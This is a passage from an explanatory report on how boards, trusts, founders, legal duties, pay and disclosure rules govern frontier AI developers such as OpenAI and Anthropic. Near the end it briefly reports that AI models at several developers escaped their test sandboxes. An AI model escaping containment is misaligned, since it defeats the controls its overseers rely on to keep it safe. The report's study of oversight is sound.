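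A director with no shares loses no money from a delay but is not rewarded for hard work. Suppose this director earns a flat fee of $300,000 a year, hopes to serve three more years, and thinks a serious quarrel with the chief executive would raise the chance of losing the seat by 20 percentage points. The expected loss from the quarrel is 0.2 × $900,000, or $180,000. The director would also have to spend days reading test reports to know whether the quarrel was worth having, so it is easier to read the summary and agree.

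A single long term that nobody can renew or cut short would remove the $180,000 penalty. It would also remove any reward for good service, so it depends on choosing conscientious people, as flat salaries for regulators do. Another option is to pay directors in shares they must keep for several years after leaving. They would then lose money if a hidden problem came out later, but harm to outsiders would still affect their pay only to the extent that it lowered the share price.

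### The OpenAI crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and it had a clear legal right to dismiss him. Its independent directors held no shares in the business, so they had no money at stake. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

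More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many owned stakes in the commercial arm, and a planned sale would have let them cash in some of their holdings at a company valuation of about $86 billion. An employee who expected $2 million from the sale could have lost most of it if OpenAI collapsed.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, because they could go together without ending up unemployed. It also meant that Microsoft would keep access to the staff even if OpenAI collapsed.

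Money was probably not the only reason for the revolt. Many employees admired Altman, the board gave them almost no explanation, and signing became easier once most colleagues had signed. But the result fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model well. The directors seem to have weighed Altman against a possible successor, and then discovered that the whole staff might leave if they replaced him. His bargaining power was therefore greatest in the days after they dismissed him, and the settlement included a new board.

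An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model. The crisis still shows that directors with full legal authority but no shares can lose to people who have shares and another job to go to. A board that acted on a frightening test result might have kept more of the staff on its side, especially if it published the result. It would still need a new chief executive ready to start. It could also promise that any planned sale of employees' shares would go ahead whoever was in charge, so that employees' savings would depend less on the chief executive keeping the job.

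### OpenAI's present structure

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it. Under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

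These are strong powers, but the foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, its stake was worth about $130 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 10% would leave the foundation with $13 billion less for its charitable work, so even a director who owns no shares might hesitate to order one.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they would have to remove themselves if they wanted to replace that board for being reckless. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that under this arrangement "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

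Two members of the Safety and Security Committee are not on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a director of the foundation only. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. They therefore owe no duty to the company's investors, but they also cannot vote when the commercial board approves budgets or chooses a chief executive.

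In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to use the committee's power even if doing so lowers the company's value. As with David Sacks at the White House, the choice of person probably mattered more than his financial incentives. But Christiano is one member of a committee and cannot halt a release alone.

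The committee's power also has no effect unless the committee decides to use it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee is divided, busy or late, the release goes ahead. If a rule required the committee's written approval for the most capable models, a divided committee would delay the release.

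### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, separates ownership from control more sharply than OpenAI does. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
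| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by general vote, and the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days.

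The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together about a tenth of the company, so they have a majority of the general vote with a small part of the ownership. At the $83 offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion, and a 10% fall would have cost each founder about $2 billion. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gave a higher value before the sale, equivalent to nearly $29 billion each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, the causes they support will bear most of any loss, and each founder's own part of the $2 billion would be about $400 million, which is still far more than the $5 million stake in the earlier example.

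The trustees are meant to balance these interests. According to Anthropic, they hold no equity, take no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have elected new ones since. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they elect new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal.

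Short terms make it easy to replace a lazy trustee, but they also mean that a trustee who quarrels with the others could lose the seat within a year. A trustee the others like could stay for decades. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic also has some influence over the choice. It says the trustees consult it when picking their successors. Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules do not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She can learn whom the trustees are considering before they appoint anyone, though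 they do not need her consent.

A trustee may also hope for a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the resulting vacancy). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee to get the post. But the other trustees now know that such moves are possible, and the prospect of a well-paid executive job gives even a trustee without shares a financial interest in the company. A rule that barred trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would reduce that interest. Few trustees depend on AI developers for a career, so the rule should shrink the supply of candidates much less than a similar rule for technical evaluators would.

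Amazon and Google have leverage over Anthropic without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Zinner reports that they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering. Several suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence a safety decision. Anthropic should be able to resist a supplier's pressure for a while, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026.

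### Can the trust be overruled?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included ways to change it. In the 2023 design, most changes needed the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

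Critics also worried about a clause that lets the company and groups of long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement in court. The clause is less alarming than it sounds, because someone needs the right to sue trustees who ignore their instructions, and this trust, which exists to serve a purpose, has no beneficiaries who could.

The secrecy was a better reason for concern, and it lasted into the autumn of 2026. That October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust can choose.

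The prospectus weakens part of the original objection. Outside investors are unlikely to abolish the trust by themselves, because Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes and public investors cannot outvote the founders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's employees may be more committed to safety than OpenAI's were, but many have much of their wealth in the company.

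The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override, nobody could correct a trust that had become careless or eccentric. But founders and employees could also use the override in a dispute over whether to delay a profitable model. Anthropic could reduce that danger by making any change to the trust's powers take effect only after a year. The trustees would then keep their authority until the immediate dispute was over, and the public would have time to notice the change.

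The trust has little direct control over the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They give advice and must be told in advance about a few major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Otherwise they rely on the directors they choose. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

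For part of 2026, the trust did not even hold its majority on the board. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trust gives up a vote while a seat is vacant, a deadline of, say, 60 days for filling vacancies would be an easy improvement.

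### The end of the unilateral pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The trust was designed for questions like this, since the company said in 2023 that the trustees would leave ordinary business alone and focus on long-range issues, such as whether its leaders had an incentive to assess catastrophic risks carefully instead of racing to be first to market.

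Under the policy that Anthropic was replacing, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object to the change but not veto it. The directors they had chosen also did not make up a majority of the board. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February, but one of the four, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, did not join until April, so the trust had chosen at most three of the directors in office when the company made the change.

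No trustee or director publicly resigned over the decision, and the trust did not remove any of the directors it had chosen. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, since a company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that may be less careful, and a disinterested person could accept that argument. They may instead have objected in private and lost, or not examined the question closely. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, so they cannot judge from this episode whether the trust is independent, only that it let a major safety commitment go without visible resistance.

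Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. The first trustees included Christiano, who had spent his career on AI safety. The four trustees in office when Anthropic went public were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They are distinguished and probably hard to intimidate, but none made a career in AI safety, so they would need expert help to argue with the company's researchers about whether a safeguard is adequate.

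### Founder control at Meta, Google and SpaceX

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes in 2025 with roughly an eighth of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can advise him or resign, but he can replace any of them. Elon Musk holds a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, and both men are also chief executives of their companies. The White House accord calls for outside reviewers to report directly to a company's board, but at Meta and SpaceX the directors who would receive those reports keep their seats only as long as the chief executive wants them.

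Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but do not run it. They can therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Whether that makes Google more careful depends on what Page and Brin want, and each owns enough shares to lose billions of dollars from a serious delay.

Founder control can protect safety work from impatient investors, because a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse to release a model however far the share price falls. Few other chief executives could do that. The same votes also protect a founder who wants to go faster. At Meta and SpaceX, no one inside the company can overrule that choice. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors could in principle overrule it, because the founders' shares do not elect them.

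Investors have not punished companies for this arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not show that founder control improves performance, because founders with the best prospects can demand the most control, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. They also measure only returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

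Once the founders' special share disappears, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because only one group comes up for election each year. They also shield directors against pressure from shareholders with good reasons to replace them. Most large American companies have moved to annual elections.

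### Powers in use and powers on paper

Overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have used their powers of appointment much more than their powers to stop or remove anyone.

| Power | Who holds it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI's board | Used in 2023 and reversed within days |
| Remove directors of OpenAI's commercial company | OpenAI Foundation | No known use |
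| Halt an OpenAI release | Safety and Security Committee | No known use |
| Elect a majority of Anthropic's directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Used, with one seat empty for months |
| Remove those directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No known use |
| Overrule the trust | Anthropic's founders and employees together | No known use |

The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a risky model can work even if the committee never uses it. Managers who expect a halt may fix the model before the committee sees it. But the committee's record would look the same if its members never seriously considered a halt. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing, for each major model, when the committee received the test results, what changes it asked for and whether the company made them. If the company regularly made those changes before release, that would show the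 committee had influence, even if it never ordered a halt.

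## Directors' legal duties and access to information

A director with the power to halt a model loses nothing by never using it unless someone can later hold that director responsible. Company law provides one way to do this, by letting shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for losses the directors caused. Settlements in these suits can exceed $100 million, but directors themselves almost never pay.

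### What a director can lose in court

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Under the state's business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict of interest. Directors who read the test results, discussed them and approved a model would have a strong defence even if the release ended in disaster.

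The rule also protects strict boards. *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court's backing of Market Basket CEO firing* (2026) describes a suit over the dismissal of Arthur Demoulas, who ran a supermarket chain. The judge upheld the dismissal because three directors had rationally concluded that his resistance to oversight threatened the company. A board that dismissed the head of an AI developer for hiding test results could expect similar protection. The rule does not protect directors from pressure outside court, such as the opposition from staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

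Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The legislature responded the next year by letting companies adopt charter provisions that waive damages for directors' carelessness, and most large companies did. The waiver cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a plaintiff seeking damages from directors it protects has to prove one of those.

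Insurance covers most of the remaining liability. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final judgment, so directors who settle before the verdict remain covered. Plaintiffs also have a reason to settle, since a verdict of bad faith could leave them with no insurer to collect from. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American listed companies paid anything out of their own pockets.

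Srinivasan (2005) followed 409 companies that had to correct their published earnings between 1997 and 2001. Directors of those that had overstated their profits lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards within three years. For a director with two other seats, each paying $300,000 a year for five more years, losing a quarter of that income would cost $750,000. At the earlier ratio of 100 to 1 between the possible loss and the cost of care, that would justify only $7,500 worth of extra effort a year, which a director could spend on a single test report.

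### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty, is the main basis for holding directors liable despite the waiver. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board. They can breach the duty by having no such system, or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Since 2006 Delaware courts have treated either failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, and a charter cannot waive liability for that.

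Plaintiffs almost always lost such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the directors pointed to sanitation manuals, outside audits and compliance with food regulations. But the board had no food-safety committee or procedure for regular safety reports, and its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests. JD Supra explains that managers decided whether to mention food safety in their reports to the board. Delaware's Supreme Court held that a board must at least "try" to create its own system (quoted in Skadden, 2019).

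That ruling only allowed the suit to continue. The trial, the first ever on an oversight claim, began in February 2026. A vice president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011 and that the chief executive, Paul Kruse, had stopped further tests and sold the products (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). After the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable, because bad faith is hard to prove. The case may have reached trial partly because Blue Bell had little of the insurance that usually funds settlements (Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026)).

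Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge let shareholders sue the company's directors on two grounds. The first was that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item at board meetings. The second was that the board had, on the facts alleged, knowingly ignored the warning given by the first crash. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of cases exposing independent directors to personal liability after product-safety failures.

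The directors settled two months later. OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reports that their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, less legal fees, and the directors paid nothing. Families of the dead had to bring their own claims. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise, keep an independent chair and hire an ombudsman for employees who feared retaliation (Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*). In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 Max in flight. Better-informed directors had not stopped bad work in the factory, though one accident does not prove that the reforms failed.

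The duty also gives directors who fear liability an incentive to set up a system that produces regular, reassuring reports. They risk liability if the board has no reporting system or if it gets a clear warning and does nothing. Courts ask whether directors made an honest effort, but seldom examine the quality of the reports.

### Whether AI safety counts

Under *Marchand*, boards must do the most to oversee compliance that is "essential and mission critical". Safety at OpenAI or Anthropic should meet that description, since both companies depend on a few models and describe safety as part of their purpose. Alphabet's directors could argue that frontier AI is only one of its many businesses, but Boeing also had a large defence business, and the court still let an oversight claim against its directors proceed.

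A harder obstacle is that the duty mainly concerns obeying the law. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a suit over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages because directors have no duty to protect shareholders from bad business risks. The closest precedent for AI may be the suit over SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers used to break into its customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. The board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the suit, partly because the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law.

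Until recently, few safety laws applied to frontier AI. The new disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore matter to directors even where the fines are small. A board that ignores signs that its company is breaking these laws is in a weaker legal position than SolarWinds' board was. Directors are also not allowed to decide that breaking the law is worth the fine. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, lists a knowing violation of law as a separate form of bad faith, alongside failures of oversight. If a late incident report cost a developer $1 million in fines but saved it $500 million by avoiding delay, directors who approved filing it late would still have breached their duty.

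Law360's *Operational AI Washing* found no final Delaware decision that applied the duty of oversight to AI, but shareholders have begun to bring such claims. A suit described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that Google was training its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. These claims will probably begin with copyright and privacy, because the law there is older and the losses are easier to count. Meta's leaders agreed to a $190 million settlement of oversight claims over the misuse of personal data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

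### Who can sue, and for whose losses

A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf usually has to show that a majority of its directors could not judge the claim impartially. In *Marchand*, this depended on one director, W. J. Rankin. He owed his career at Blue Bell to the Kruse family, which had also supported a campaign that led to a building being named after him. The shareholder also needs evidence of what the board knew. Bloomberg Law reports that Delaware responded to the growing number of oversight suits with a law restricting investors' access to internal documents. Investors were challenging that law when the Blue Bell trial began.

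Directors of a public benefit corporation can also be sued for failing to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders can bring this claim, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. In a private company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in October 2025, they would need shares worth $10 billion. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to the people the mission is meant to benefit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith for directors without a conflict of interest, so the usual waiver of damages protects them.

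State attorneys general can act against the directors of a charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation, without owning shares. Nobody has a comparable role at Anthropic, whose trust must rely on its power to replace directors.

Harm to outsiders counts in an oversight suit only when it becomes a loss to the company. If an accident did $50 billion of damage and the developer paid $2 billion in fines and compensation, shareholders could claim the $2 billion on the company's behalf, but not the other $48 billion. Stronger liability to victims would therefore also strengthen the duty of oversight. Bankruptcy is a partial exception, because a trustee can then sue the directors for the benefit of creditors, including victims with unpaid claims. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that oversight claims over the failed drug maker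 Teligent survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025.

Companies can also leave Delaware, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved its legal home to Texas. Texas law presumes that directors act in good faith, and a lawyer told Bloomberg Law that plaintiffs there must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares, or $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion, before suing on its behalf.

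### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Even directors who fear a lawsuit can act only on what managers tell them. OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, one of the directors who later voted to dismiss Sam Altman. OpenAI had expected little from the launch, and the underlying technology was not new, so managers may not have meant to keep the board uninformed. But the directors, though independent by most standards, did not know about the launch of what became the most important product in the company's history.

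Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain why independence can make this problem worse. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The more the chief executive reveals, the better the board's advice, but the easier it is for the board to interfere. A chief executive has little to fear from sharing information with a friendly board, but may prefer to withhold it from a strict one and go without the advice.

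In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chief executive must decide whether to tell the board about a bad test result. The board's advice would be worth $3 million to the chief executive, who would lose $10 million if the board delayed the launch. The chief executive therefore reports the result only if the chance of a delay is below 30%. A friendly board that would delay 20% of launches after bad results hears about every bad result and delays 20% of those launches, while a strict board that would delay half of them hears about no bad results and delays no launches.

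The strict board can fix this by penalizing concealment. If hiding the result would cost the chief executive another $4 million on average, through dismissal or lost pay, the executive does better by disclosing it as long as the chance of delay is no more than 70%. Alternatively, someone else can send the board the result. Adams and Ferreira also find that separating advice from monitoring, as German companies do with their two boards, removes the drawback of independent monitors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a monitor of this kind, but it depends on the company's staff for test results.

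Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether the usefulness of outside directors depends on how easily they can get information about the company. Companies normally choose their own directors, so simply comparing companies with more and fewer outsiders is misleading, because a company in trouble may add outsiders, who then seem to have caused the trouble. The economists instead used American rules introduced after the Enron scandal, which forced some companies to add independent directors while others already complied. They judged how hard information was to get by how many financial analysts followed a company and how accurately and consistently those analysts predicted its earnings. On average, outside directors made little difference to performance, but they improved it where information was easy to get and reduced it where information was hard to get.

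Frontier developers publish more about their models than many companies do about their products, but the most worrying tests are confidential and hard for a non-specialist to interpret. These developers therefore probably belong with the companies where information is hard for outside directors to get. However, the study measured profits and share values, and an outside director who lowers profits by insisting on a delay may benefit the public.

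The same caution applies to a study of the financial crisis by Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012). Among 296 large financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns in 2007 and 2008, partly because they raised more new capital during the crisis, which diluted existing shareholders. But more capital also made a bank less likely to need a public rescue, so some of the poor returns may have resulted from prudence rather than failure.

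### Reports that bypass the chief executive

The evidence for having a powerful risk officer is stronger. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 large American bank groups on their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive, and if its risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, and were less exposed to extreme losses. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

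Neither study proves that strong risk officers made banks more cautious, because cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint them. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by following banks from 1995 to 2010 and relating each year's risk to the previous year's score. Their study is also more relevant to AI than most board studies because it measures exposure to rare, large losses and not just average profits.

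A frontier developer could copy the arrangement by giving its head of safety a direct line to the board, regular meetings with directors without the chief executive present, and protection from dismissal without the board's consent. European banking rules already give bank risk officers that protection. The case of MF Global, an American brokerage, shows why it is necessary and why it may not be enough. The firm's risk officer, Michael Roseman, questioned its large bet on European government debt and took his concerns to the directors, who approved larger positions anyway. The firm replaced him in early 2011 and went bankrupt that October.

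An internal audit team checks whether the safety staff do what the company says they do. Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need one that reports to the board and is separate from the people who build models or manage their risks. At Blue Bell, such a team could have told directors that the chief executive had stopped a series of tests. But internal auditors work for the company, and few of them can judge an AI safety test. They are better suited to factual questions, such as whether a planned test took place, who cancelled it if it didn't, and whether the final report matches the raw results.

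Directors also need someone to explain those results. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to pay for whatever advisers their audit committees choose to hire, but it gives safety committees no similar right. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, a small amount for a developer with billions in revenue. The safety committee should control this budget so that managers cannot cut it when directors ask awkward questions.

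### Pay tied to safety

Owning shares in the company is a poor substitute for legal duties and access to information, because it cannot motivate directors to guard against risks they don't know about. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these executives held shares in their own banks worth, on average, more than eight times their annual pay. Banks whose chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and by some measures did worse. Most of the executives kept their shares and lost heavily, so they probably had not seen the danger.

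Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns made about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before both banks collapsed. Regulators responded by making banks defer part of their executives' bonuses for several years and cancel or reclaim them (a "clawback") if problems came to light.

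To deter misconduct, a clawback has to take more than the bonus the misconduct earned. Suppose a manager earns $1 million for launching a model on time by hiding a flaw, and the flaw has a 40% chance of emerging before the deferral ends. If the manager could lose only that $1 million, the expected loss would be $400,000, so hiding the flaw would still be profitable. The amount at risk must exceed $2.5 million, so the company would need to hold back earlier bonuses or shares as well.

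Boards are often reluctant to claw back executives' pay. Wells Fargo reclaimed or cancelled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay because employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, but it acted only after a public scandal. Boeing let Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive during the 737 Max crashes, leave with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. American listed companies must now reclaim bonuses based on financial statements that they later correct, but that rule does not cover safety failures. A developer could make its safety clawback automatic too, for example when an executive withholds a required test result from the board.

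Rewards for a good safety record are easier to get wrong. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company described that year as its best ever for safety and paid bonuses accordingly, because its formula measured how often workers got hurt and how severe those incidents could have been. An AI developer that rewarded a low number of incidents would also give managers a reason to avoid classifying events as incidents. Paying for completed tests and prompt reports to the board is safer, though a bonus for tests can pull staff away from looking for new dangers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

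Microsoft has tried a related scheme for cybersecurity. In 2024, after government investigators criticized its security, it based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to cut his cash bonus that year, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, mostly because of share awards. At Anthropic, no plausible safety bonus could outweigh the founders' shares. A bonus could matter more to the managers below them, who decide which tests to run and what goes into the board's papers.

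## Rules that require companies to disclose risks and incidents

Officials, customers and the people a model might harm cannot dismiss a chief executive who hides a bad test result, as a board can, and they know little about a developer's unreleased models except what it chooses to tell them. Governments can require developers to disclose more. The reasons frontier AI developers do not reveal everything voluntarily, as companies in theory might, show what a disclosure law has to do.

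### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the theory in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety levels from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Each knows its own level and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Customers pay more for safer models and assume that a silent developer is as safe as the average silent developer.

| Developers still silent | Level customers assume | Next to publish |
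|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

If developer 5 stays silent, customers assume its safety level is the average, 3, so it publishes its level. The average of the remaining four is then 2.5, so developer 4 also does better by publishing, and developers 3 and 2 follow for the same reason. Only developer 1, the least safe, stays silent, and customers can infer its level from that. A disclosure law would have no effect in such a market.

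### Why silence hides more in practice

The theory assumes that customers know each developer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't know this, developers with poor results can stay silent. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The five that ran no test have nothing to publish, and their average level is 3. If the developers that tested and got a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the seven silent developers have an average level of 18/7, or about 2.6. That is better than a 1 or a 2, so those two gain by not publishing, while a developer with a 3 still gains by publishing.

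If customers expected nine in ten developers to have run the test, a developer that published no result would look worse, and only those at level 1 would withhold theirs. A rule requiring developers to list the tests they had run, even without the results, would therefore pressure them to publish the results.

A company's silence about AI incidents is hard to interpret. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped from test environments. The other developers might have had no escapes, failed to notice them, or kept them secret. Meta has since disclosed its own incidents.

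Outsiders must also be able to check what a company publishes. If the least safe developer can claim to be the safest and nobody can prove otherwise, outsiders have no reason to believe that claim from anyone, and the safest developer gains little by making it. Because frontier developers set their own tests, "low risk" may mean different things at two companies even when both are honest.

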